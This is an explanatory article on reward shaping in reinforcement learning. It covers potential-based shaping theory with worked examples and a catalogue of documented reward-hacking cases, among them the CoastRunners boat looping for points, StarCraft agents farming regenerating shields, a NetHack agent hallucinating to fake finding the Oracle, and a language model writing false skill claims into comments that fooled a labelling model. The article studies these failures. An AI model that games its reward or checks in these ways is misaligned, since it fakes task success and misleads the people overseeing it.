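# Reward shaping for human-like responses to environmental change, and the unintended strategies it can produce

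## What is reward shaping, and what is a human-like response to change?

Reward shaping means giving a reinforcement learning agent extra reward, on top of the reward for the task itself, to steer what it learns. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Designers usually use shaping to speed up learning, but some use it to make an agent react to a changing world roughly as a person would, for instance by getting used to good fortune or growing wary of a place where something hurt it. In both cases, the agent learns from the reward as written, and the behaviour that earns the most reward is sometimes not what the designer intended.

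### An agent looking for food

In a simple example, an agent moves around a small grid of squares with food in one corner. The agent's *state* is the square it stands on, which is all it can observe. Its *actions* are to step north, south, east or west, or to eat. Eating where the food is brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode; everything else brings 0. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

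How good a policy is depends on the *return*, the total of the rewards that follow. Designers usually discount it. They multiply each reward by a number γ between 0 and 1, the *discount factor*, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent three steps from the food eats on its fourth action, and its return is 0.9³, about 0.73. If it wastes two steps on the way, the return drops to 0.9⁵, about 0.59. The best, or *optimal*, policy therefore takes a shortest route, although the designer never specified a route.

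At the start the agent has no information about where the food is. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, a study of habituation to which a later section returns, use a standard method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of *Q-values*. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it compares that estimate with what the step turned out to be worth:

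δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. Until the agent first eats, every δ is zero and it learns nothing. The first meal raises the value of eating in that corner to 0.5. In the next episode, the step into the corner gains a value of half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Value spreads back along the route by one square per successful episode, so a step taken three squares from the food gets its first positive value on the fourth success. The agent also has to keep trying different actions, so Dubey and colleagues' agents usually take the action with the highest Q-value but pick one at random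 with a small probability ε.

The same terms apply to much larger systems, such as language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train these models, treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, which is the same problem as in the distant food example. The survey presents shaping as a way to provide denser, more informative signals.

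### What the designer wants and what the agent receives

In the grid, the 1 for eating is the *task reward*, which represents what the designer wants done. A *shaping term* is any reward that the designer adds to it, such as 0.1 for a step towards the food. The *subjective reward* is the whole signal from which the agent learns. Dubey and colleagues make the same distinction between "objective" and "subjective" rewards. The r in the Q-learning update is always the subjective reward, so the Q-values also estimate subjective reward. The agent cannot distinguish the task reward from the shaping terms within that signal.

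The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Psychologists define it as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations (Fernandez, 2020, *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*), which means that the trainer rewards a rough version of the target behaviour and then rewards only closer and closer versions. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner first did this by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, where he and two students taught a pigeon to knock a wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals".

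A year later *LOOK* magazine brought Skinner a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall, which he did in twenty minutes. He had taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge the height of each jump, and Peterson suspects that the stripes also guided the dog. If so, Agnes was jumping at the stripes, which nobody had planned and no one watching would have noticed.

By the 1990s roboticists were borrowing the method directly. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks from the same innate behaviours through well-timed reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, however, the meaning of "shaping" changed. Skinner kept raising the standard as the animal improved, whereas a designer who shapes a reward typically adds one term and leaves it unchanged. The abstract of *Reinforcement Learning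 and Shaping* notes that earlier shaping functions were static in this way and proposes one that emerges from the agent's first experiences.

### Faster learning or different behaviour

An encyclopedia entry, *Reward Shaping*, defines the technique by its original purpose, which is to make a problem easier to learn by supplementing the reward. The designer wants the agent to learn the behaviour that the task reward already favours, but sooner.

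Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed how far a reward can differ from the task reward and still help an agent do the task. They treated choosing a reward as a search, an approach now known as the optimal reward framework. The experimenter fixes a learning agent, a range of environments and a fitness function, which serves as the task reward and scores the agent's whole life. The experimenter then simulates agents' lives under each candidate reward. The candidate that yields the highest average fitness is the optimal reward for that agent in those environments.

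In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised the agent 0.05 for each step spent hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst in this way. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the extra penalty for thirst and peaked at 0.04. Other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for far longer, but those agents ate too rarely.

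Rewarding something the designer does not care about can, within a narrow range, help with something the designer does care about. But the method requires an exhaustive search, which is rarely feasible beyond a toy grid, and someone must already be able to score an agent's whole lifetime correctly.

The second purpose is to get behaviour that the task reward would not produce. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* describes shaping as an artificial increment that encourages or discourages behaviours, which fits this purpose well. Suppose the designer of the food grid wants the agent to pause when an unfamiliar object appears, as a cautious person might. Pausing delays the meal, so if the grid contains no danger, a policy that pauses is worse under the task reward alone than one that does not. An agent that learns well will therefore stop pausing unless the shaping term rewards pausing enough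 to outweigh the delay.

Human-like behaviour usually requires shaping that changes which policy is best, which is risky. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of shaping term that never changes the best policy, as a later section explains. That form suits a designer who only wants faster learning. A designer who wants a human-like pause when the environment changes has to change the best policy on purpose, and may change other behaviour too.

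Exceptions occur when people's behaviour is also the best behaviour for the task, or when a human motive serves only as an aid to learning. Dubey and colleagues gave agents habituation and comparison to help them learn, and measured success by the task reward.

### What makes a reward human-like

A human-like response to change could mean several things. When people's circumstances improve, they tend to enjoy the improvement for a while and then get used to it, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. People also compare what they have with what they hoped for, hesitate at the unfamiliar, and look at how others are reacting. Some of these are patterns of behaviour and others are patterns of feeling. A reward designed to imitate a feeling may not produce the behaviour that goes with it in people, and an agent may show that behaviour without having anything like the feeling.

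One approach builds a human motive into the reward. To imitate habituation, Dubey and colleagues subtract the reward the agent expected from the reward it receives, so a familiar meal is less rewarding than a surprising one. The agent then does whatever maximizes this adjusted reward, and its behavior may not look human.

A *human-likeness reward* is instead based on the agent's outward behavior. The designer might collect examples of people crossing the grid and reward the agent according to how closely its path resembles theirs, or how readily a judge takes it for a person's. The agent can earn this reward without having the reasons people had for walking as they did.

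The designer can also let people supply the reward. *The Interactive Shaping Problem* describes a trainer who watches the agent and sends it occasional positive and negative signals. Language model developers do something similar, but less directly. In the common procedure that Yang and colleagues describe, annotators or automated judges compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give the preferred answers higher scores, which become the reward. Human judgement influences this reward, but the agent need not behave like a human, since a trainer might well prefer an agent that never hesitates.

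The approaches can overlap. A rater who scores answers for how human they sound is both supplying the reward and scoring resemblance.

### When the food moves

Suppose the agent has learned the route to the north-east corner perfectly, and the food then moves to the south-west. The agent's response depends on whether it is still learning.

If it is, the environment is *non-stationary*, meaning that its rewards or dynamics change while the agent is learning. The agent walks to the old corner, eats, and gets nothing. With the numbers used above, this first failure lowers the value of eating there only from 1 to 0.95, because the update still includes the expected value of a meal at the next step. The agent must fail many more times before it stops preferring the old route, and it must then find the new corner by exploring. Dubey and colleagues point out that this rigidity is typical of methods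 that, like Q-learning, keep no model of the environment, because after a change the agent has to relearn its values from direct experience. A person who found no food in the old corner would probably look elsewhere after a try or two. A shaping term can help because it continues to affect the updates, and Dubey and colleagues report that their subjective reward helped substantially in non-stationary settings.

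A second experiment by Singh and colleagues includes a change of this kind. Their agent lived among boxes it could open. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. For the next 10,000, a closed box always held food, which the agent could catch only while the box was half open. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent than the alternatives. Under that reward, the agent learned to open boxes while doing so was still useless, and it ate at a nearly steady rate as soon as food appeared. Under the best fitness-based reward, the agent had to learn about boxes from step 10,000 onwards. However, the search tested every candidate on lives that included this change, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the winning reward to help as much with a different change.

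Now suppose the designer switches learning off before the food moves. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those met afterwards. The agent keeps going to the old corner and never eats, even if the designer wrote exactly the right reward. No reward, shaped or not, can change its behaviour now, because its Q-values are fixed. The online primer *Reward Function Design* says that when agents plan using learned values, training tends to make those values approximate the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations.

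Movement alone does not count as either kind of change. If the agent could see the food, and the food had moved throughout training, the food's position would be part of the state.

### Changed optimum and learning failure

An *unintended strategy* is any learned policy that the designer did not want, whatever its cause. *Reward hacking* is a narrower term for earning high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which Yang and colleagues describe as exploiting unintended shortcuts. Both terms apply whether the fault lies in the reward or in the learning.

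In a *changed optimum*, the shaped reward makes a different policy the best one. For example, a designer who wants the agent to take an interest in changes around it might give a reward of 0.2 whenever a door on the grid opens or closes. If the agent is beside a door it can operate, three steps from the food, going to eat is worth 0.73, while opening and shutting the door forever is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + … = 2. The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore to stay at the door and never eat. This is also reward hacking, and longer training would only reinforce it.

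In a *learning failure*, the best policy is still the one the designer wanted, but the agent learns a worse one. For example, suppose a wall with a single gap crosses the grid, and the food is on the square just beyond the gap. To imitate wariness, the designer subtracts 0.3 from the reward for stepping into the gap. From the square in front of it, going through is worth −0.3 + 0.81 = 0.51, which is better than staying put for 0. But all the Q-values start at 0. The first time the agent steps into the gap, the value of that step falls to −0.15, while the value of every action on the near side is still 0. If the agent turns back before it finds the food, and the designer has allowed little random exploration, it may never go through again, a problem that more exploration would fix.

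If the charge rises from 0.3 to 0.9, going through the gap is worth −0.09. Staying on the near side is then the best policy, and exploration will not help. In both cases, an observer would see an agent that keeps away from the gap. Telling them apart requires working out how much subjective reward the desired policy would have earned. This takes one line of arithmetic on a grid, but in a large system nobody may know what the best policy is.

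## Which shaped rewards have produced strategies nobody intended?

Most of the documented cases involve a reward for progress. When a goal takes the agent a long time to reach, the designer rewards signs of progress toward it, and the agent learns to produce those signs whether or not they lead to the goal. Nearly all the researchers came across this while working on something else. Their evidence is uneven, consisting of a few measured scores, many recollections of their own work, and some stories about other people's.

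### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, which meant learning to balance and steer at the same time. Rewarding only arrival would have taught it very little, because a beginner falls off long before reaching the goal. According to the usual account, they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. It earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer and lost nothing on the rest.

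The obvious fix is to penalize moving away from the goal, and the next section gives the penalty that leaves such a loop with no net reward. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get their agent to the goal. They report the circling only as an anecdote about an early attempt and don't say how many runs ended that way. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer learning algorithms to steer a simulated bicycle to a target without shaping, so the shaped reward may have been needed only because earlier algorithms were weak.

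The soccer case is weaker evidence because Ng and colleagues were retelling a story about someone else's agent, without numbers or a fix. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded the agent for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and keep touching it, which earned more reward than playing the game. Still, Ng and colleagues already described such bugs as well known in 1999.

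### The boat that never finished

The most famous case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for getting round the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with good racing.

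The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. OpenAI measured this figure but does not give the number of runs or players. It reports no fix, but suggests training on human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to complete the course, or adding a small amount of human feedback on the agent's episodes.

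OpenAI trained the boat agent on the game's score alone, so the points were not a shaping term added to a separate task reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's account of agents that do what an objective literally specifies without achieving what the designer intended, nevertheless describes them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The targets do resemble a shaping term, because they lie along the route and a player who is already trying to win will pick them up on the way. But the agent had no such aim to begin with. The case is therefore good evidence of what repeatable points do to a learning agent, but it does little to show that adding a shaping term to a correct task reward will spoil it.

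### Shields, monsters and flowers

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories, contains cleaner examples. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build a benchmark based on the war game StarCraft II. Each unit in an army has its own learning agent, and the agents are supposed to coordinate their attacks and defeat the enemy quickly. To guide the agents, the designers rewarded damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. But the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that grow back. Instead of killing Protoss units, the agents let the shields recover and then depleted them again.

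This is shaping in the full sense, because the designers wrote the reward to help agents towards a victory that they could have rewarded directly. The designers patched it, though Dharna and colleagues do not describe the patch. Jakob Foerster recalls that agents also found an unintended strategy in early experiments without shaping. The reward rose, and the team thought training was going to plan until they watched the agents play. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, so that StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought competently on their behalf. The team changed the boundary so that the computer player could not step in. Both accounts are researchers' recollections of their own work.

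NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is closer to the boat race. To win, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore tend to train them on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. This evidence is somewhat better than one person's memory, because the behaviour appeared in many entries to a public contest. However, Dharna and colleagues don't say how many, and they don't mention a fix.

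Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent comes closest of these cases to a human-like response to change. To encourage exploration, Whidden's program kept shrunken copies of earlier screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen did not closely match any of them. At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters wandered about. The combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, and watching them was easier than walking to the next town. When Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This too is the designer's own account, but it includes a fix that worked.

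### The wrong face of the brick

Other unintended strategies work without repetition. In an experiment Popov and colleagues published in 2017, a robot arm at DeepMind was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The agent turned the red brick upside down, which raised that face without stacking the bricks.

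If the two bricks are equally tall, the red brick's bottom face is one brick's height above the table whether the brick is stacked on the blue one or lying on its back. Both positions earn the same reward, but flipping the brick is much easier than lifting it, aligning it and letting go. With discounting, the quicker route is even slightly better. Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They suggested this three years later, in a second-hand account of the case, and don't report that anyone tried it.

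An older hardware experiment has the same fault. Bird and Layzell (2002), whose work Dharna and colleagues retell, used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The scoring resembled reward shaping, although this was not reinforcement learning. Circuits earned points for a steady signal at the target frequency, and also for producing any signal at all, even noise, to give the search an easy starting point. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output was not stable. Closer analysis showed that the circuit was a radio receiver amplifying signals from nearby computers. The score depended on a two-millisecond sample, over which the amplified signal looked steady enough. The researchers measured the exploit directly, which is rare in this literature.

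Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the game NetHack to train a reward model, a program that gives each game state a number. They then used those numbers as a shaping reward to train an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, which was unprecedented, but it did so by searching the first level for a yellow mold to kill and eat. Eating the mold made it hallucinate, and a hallucinating player in NetHack sees every monster change into another at each step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The shaping reward had worked, but the test for success checked only for the Oracle's image next to the agent, so it counted this as a success.

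The flaw was in the task reward, and the shaping term led the agent to it. Earlier algorithms had missed the trick in the same environment, and the researchers suspect that theirs found it because it explored more deeply. Krakovna and colleagues had predicted something like this when they wrote that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way around a slight error in the specification that a poorer one would miss. So a reward that has caused no trouble with one agent may still cause trouble with a better one. The researchers measured the 40 percent, but their explanation for it is conjecture.

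### An exploit that was not the best policy

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. An OpenAI Minecraft agent does not quite fit that explanation.

Getting a diamond in Minecraft requires a long chain of steps, from gathering wood to making tools to mining, and takes a person about ten minutes. OpenAI's researchers first trained a model to imitate a large number of online videos of people playing, then continued with reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for obtaining items. A glitch in the game let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, by clicking on the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The agent could not use the item but still received the reward for it. It collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but without a usable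 table it could not go on to make a wooden pickaxe.

Unlike the boat's strategy, this agent's strategy reduced its total reward. Dharna and colleagues explain that phantom crafting earns reward immediately but leads to a much lower total, because an agent without real tools can never reach the more valuable items. Real crafting was therefore still the better strategy under the shaped reward, but the agent failed to learn it. A second model, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human play, avoided this failure. The researchers hypothesize that it had a stronger tendency to make basic tools correctly, and so got far enough to learn that real tools lead to more reward.

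### Paying a language model by the step

Developers can shape a language model's reward by giving credit for intermediate steps of reasoning as well as the final answer. Suppose a checker gives 0.1 for every step it accepts as correct, and a right answer earns 1. Eleven true but pointless steps would then earn more than the answer. A model that learns well from such a reward would pad its reasoning, unless the designer caps the total or credits only steps that bring the answer closer.

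That is an argument about incentives, not a documented case. None of the language models in *AI Finds A Way* received rewards for separate reasoning steps. The closest case is a system that Pourcel and colleagues (2024) built to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another listed the skills each puzzle required, which determined its place in the archive. In a run that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began adding a comment at the top of its code claiming that the puzzle required various advanced skills. The labelling model copied these claims, and the archive filled up with simple scripts labelled as needing advanced skills. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments. As with the brick, the system rewarded a stand-in for what the designers wanted, in this case a description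 of the puzzle instead of the puzzle itself.

### Why the stories give no failure rate

The collection by Dharna and colleagues cannot show that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, although they write that it does. They asked colleagues and the public for stories in which an AI system had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, wrote directly to researchers who had already told them one, and then chose which to print. They did not ask for examples of shaped rewards that had worked as planned. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of shaped rewards that people have tried, and the collection has only a selection of those that went wrong. The list of around 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered by 2020 has the same limitation.

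The true rate could be lower or higher than these lists suggest. In both the StarCraft case without shaping and the Oracle case, the numbers looked good until someone watched the agent, so the lists would miss similar failures where nobody watched.

The details of these accounts also need checking. Sixteen of the 26 are new, most of them from the scientists involved, and the other ten come from public interviews, posts and papers. Dharna and colleagues aimed to verify what they printed, but they describe CoastRunners as an Atari game in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games. OpenAI wrote that it was training on the game through Universe, its own software. The error doesn't affect the point of the story, but it was made even though the original is a short blog post that anyone can read.

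A single good anecdote can establish that a particular reward, in a particular environment, allows a particular exploit. Knowing this is useful to a designer about to write a similar reward.

### Earning the same reward twice

In many of these cases the agent could collect a reward, see its progress undone, and collect the reward again. How much damage this does depends on more than the reward. Take the food grid from the previous section, with 0.1 for each step towards the food and no charge for stepping away. An agent standing on the food can eat, which is worth 1 and ends the episode. Or it can step off and on again forever, earning 0.1 on every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this pacing is worth

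0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.47

and the agent does better to eat. With a discount factor of 0.99 the same pacing is worth about 5, and the best policy is never to eat at all. A designer who raised the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted would create the exploit without touching the reward.

With a penalty of 0.1 for each step away, the agent loses a little reward on every loop. This kind of fix works for the bicycle because it had to undo its own progress before it could earn the reward again. It would not have helped with the boat or the StarCraft agents, because the targets reappeared and the shields grew back by themselves, so the agents never took a backward step that could be penalized. In those cases the designer has to stop rewarding the same thing twice, for instance by counting each target only once. Whidden's higher threshold did roughly this for the flowers.

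The brick, radio and Oracle rewards failed because each depended on a reading that the designer expected to see only when the task was done: the height of one face, two milliseconds of signal, or an image next to the player. The agent, or the evolutionary search, found an easier way to produce the reading. Repairs to such rewards add conditions. Krakovna and colleagues do this for the brick, and warn that it is easy to leave a condition out.

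## When does a shaping reward change the best policy?

If an agent gets a bonus for each step toward its goal, a designer can discourage it from circling the goal by penalizing each step away. A penalty equal to the bonus does not quite cancel it, because discounting makes whichever comes second count for less. In 1999, Ng and colleagues worked out what the bonuses and penalties must be for the agent to gain nothing by circling.

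They start from a *potential*, Φ, which gives every state a number. The designer can choose the numbers freely, though higher ones usually mark states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a shaping term on top of the task reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-based shaping* adds a reward equal to the potential of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term to any task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that for any added term without this form, there is some environment and task reward in which it makes a worse policy optimal.

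### The loop in numbers

Suppose the goal is three steps away, arriving there earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Without shaping, going straight to the goal is worth 0.81 and pacing back and forth is worth nothing. Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal:

Straight there: 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 3.52

Back and forth forever: 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

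Pacing earns much more reward than going to the goal. The agent can earn slightly more by walking two steps in before it starts to pace, but under the best policy for this reward, it never reaches the goal.

We can replace the bonus with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, the next earns 1.1, and the step into the goal earns 1 plus the task reward. A step back from distance 2 to distance 3 earns −0.7.

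Straight there: 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 3.81

Back and forth forever: (1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.81) = 3

Shaping has added exactly 3 to both totals, so going to the goal is still better than pacing by 0.81. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common misstatement by noting that a loop can earn positive shaping reward under a potential, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Even an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.3 on every step, which also comes to 3.

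### Why every policy gets the same extra

Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁). The terms in s₂ cancel in the same way, as do all the later ones. After T steps only the two ends of the sum survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

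If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, which is the 3 in the example. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy gets the same extra amount. If actions have random outcomes, the terms still cancel along every possible path, and therefore also on average.

The same argument applies from any state, so each Q-value under the shaped reward equals the original Q-value minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the ranking of the actions does not change. Ng and colleagues observed that this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best under the shaped reward is also exactly 0.1 below the best under the task reward.

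### What the converse does not rule out

In the other half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues showed that a term of any other form changes the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily the designer's. In the example above, a bonus of 1 per step changed the best policy, but any bonus below about 0.27 would have left going to the goal as the best policy. If γ rises to 0.99, that limit drops to about 0.02. A plain bonus may therefore be safe, but the designer has to calculate the limit for the task at hand and recalculate it whenever the task changes, whereas a potential requires no such calculation.

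*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. This set is larger than the set that preserves them in every task, but a designer needs to know a good deal about the task to use it.

### Multiplying, subtracting and stopping

Two simpler changes to a reward look harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number and leaves their order alone. Subtracting a constant c from every reward is also harmless in a task that never ends. Every policy then loses

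c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With a charge of 0.5 per step and γ at 0.9, every policy loses 5.

When episodes can end, a policy that ends its episode sooner incurs the per-step penalty fewer times. Suppose the agent's world also has an exit one step away, which ends the episode with no reward. Under the task reward, the goal is worth 0.81 and the exit 0. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, going to the goal is worth 0.81 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ −0.55, while leaving by the exit is worth −0.5, so the best policy is now to leave. A bonus of 0.5 per step instead favors never finishing, which is worth 5, over going to the goal, which is worth about 2.2.

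Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to a condition that designers often miss, which is that every end state must have a potential of zero. Subtracting c from every reward is the same as using a potential of c/(1 − γ) in every state, including end states. In the proof, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanished because the path went on forever. If the episode stops after T steps, that term remains, and its size depends on when and where the agent stopped. Müller and Kudenko point out that an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues on shifting rewards left out the zero-potential condition.

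Minus the distance satisfies the condition at the goal, where the distance is zero. But a designer who prefers positive numbers might use 100 minus the distance, which ranks the squares in the same order. If the exit is four squares from the goal and Φ is not set to zero at the end states, going to the goal is worth 0.81 + 0.729 × 100 − 97 = −23.29. Taking the exit is worth 0.9 × 96 − 97 = −10.6, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to leave at once. Setting Φ to zero at both the goal and the exit restores the original gap of 0.81 in favor of the goal.

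For Müller and Kudenko, end states also include the state where a training program stops an episode at a time limit. This state is easy to overlook because nothing in the environment marks it. If γ is exactly 1, so that later rewards are not discounted, Ng and colleagues also require that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

### Advice about actions

People often want to guide which action an agent takes in a state, such as turning left, as well as which states it reaches. One way to do this is to give each state-action pair its own potential, Φ(s, a). The intermediate terms in the sum still cancel, but the one left over, −Φ(s₀, a₀), now depends on the agent's first action.

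In the example, stepping towards the goal is worth 0.81, and stepping away first is worth 0.66. Suppose the designer recommends the step towards the goal by giving it a potential of 0.5 and the step away a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are then 0.31 and 0.66, so an agent that picks the larger one steps away from the goal. To get the right policy, the agent has to add each action's potential back to its Q-value before comparing the actions.

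In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a potential that the agent learns as it goes along, and mistakenly claimed that no correction was necessary if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one.

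They tested the correction on a grid of four squares with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with much more random exploration, so the method had changed which route was best under the shaped reward, rather than just making the original one harder to learn. Agents with the correction found the best route. However, when the adviser was helpful, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. The potential kept changing during training, so the amount the agent added back differed from the amount that had shaped its earlier rewards, and the difference discouraged the recommended moves.

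Behboudian and colleagues' solution, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and a separate set of values from the advice. It chooses actions using the sum of the two, with a weight on the advice values that starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, it uses the Q-values alone, though the advice has influenced the experience from which it learned them. PIES agents recovered from the bad adviser, and with good advice they learned faster than unadvised agents on a 20×20 grid and in a pole-balancing task.

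These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the experimenters tuned the speed of the fade to the quality of the advice. On the four-square grid, the advice faded over 5 episodes when it was bad and over 50 when it was good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune the fade this way, and a slow fade with bad advice would waste a lot of training.

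### Potentials that change during training

The 2015 method failed because of how it treated actions. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential over states alone can change while the agent learns without changing the optimal policies, provided each step uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived. The arrival term of one step then matches the departure term of the next, so these terms cancel in the sum as before.

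This is easy to get wrong in modern training software, which often stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing a stored step's arrival term with a newer potential while leaving its departure term as it was. Suppose the software does this on every step, after every potential except the goal's has risen by 1. Each step that does not reach the goal then brings an extra 0.9. In the example, the return from pacing forever rises from 3 to 12, while the return from going straight to the goal rises only from 3.81 to 5.52. Pacing is again the better strategy, although the designer used a potential throughout. Recomputing both terms with the new potential avoids this, but the agent then faces a series of slightly different learning problems and may not cope well with them.

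According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee holds for a changing potential that depends only on time, or on a record of past events that the agent can carry in its state, once the state includes that information. If the potential depends on the agent's changing Q-values or the contents of its memory, the proof covers only a much larger problem that includes the learner itself, so it does not show that the original task's optimal policies are preserved. This restriction affects many human-like rewards because they often depend on history. For example, a person's reaction to a meal depends on the meals before it.

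The same framework ranks methods by the strongest guarantee that has held up under scrutiny. Potential-based methods rank highest, followed by methods whose influence fades to zero, with ordinary novelty bonuses at the bottom. The 2015 advice method drops from the top rank to the bottom. The framework comes from a single-author preprint that does not select methods systematically, but its ranking separates what has been proved from what has only worked so far.

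### Correcting a reward only where it misleads

Every method so far either makes the total shaping reward independent of the agent's actions or phases the shaping out. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that neither is necessary. A shaping term can favour some actions over others indefinitely, as long as it never favours a worse action by enough to outweigh what that action loses in task reward.

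Their method, ADOPS, has the agent keep separate estimates of future task reward and future shaping reward. For example, an action might lose 0.2 of task return compared with the agent's current policy but gain 0.5 of shaping return, so the agent would take it if the shaping reward were unchanged. ADOPS cuts the shaping reward for that action by slightly more than 0.3, just enough to make it unattractive. If the action gained only 0.1 of shaping return, ADOPS would not adjust it. ADOPS also raises the shaping reward where the original term would have discouraged an action that is good for the task.

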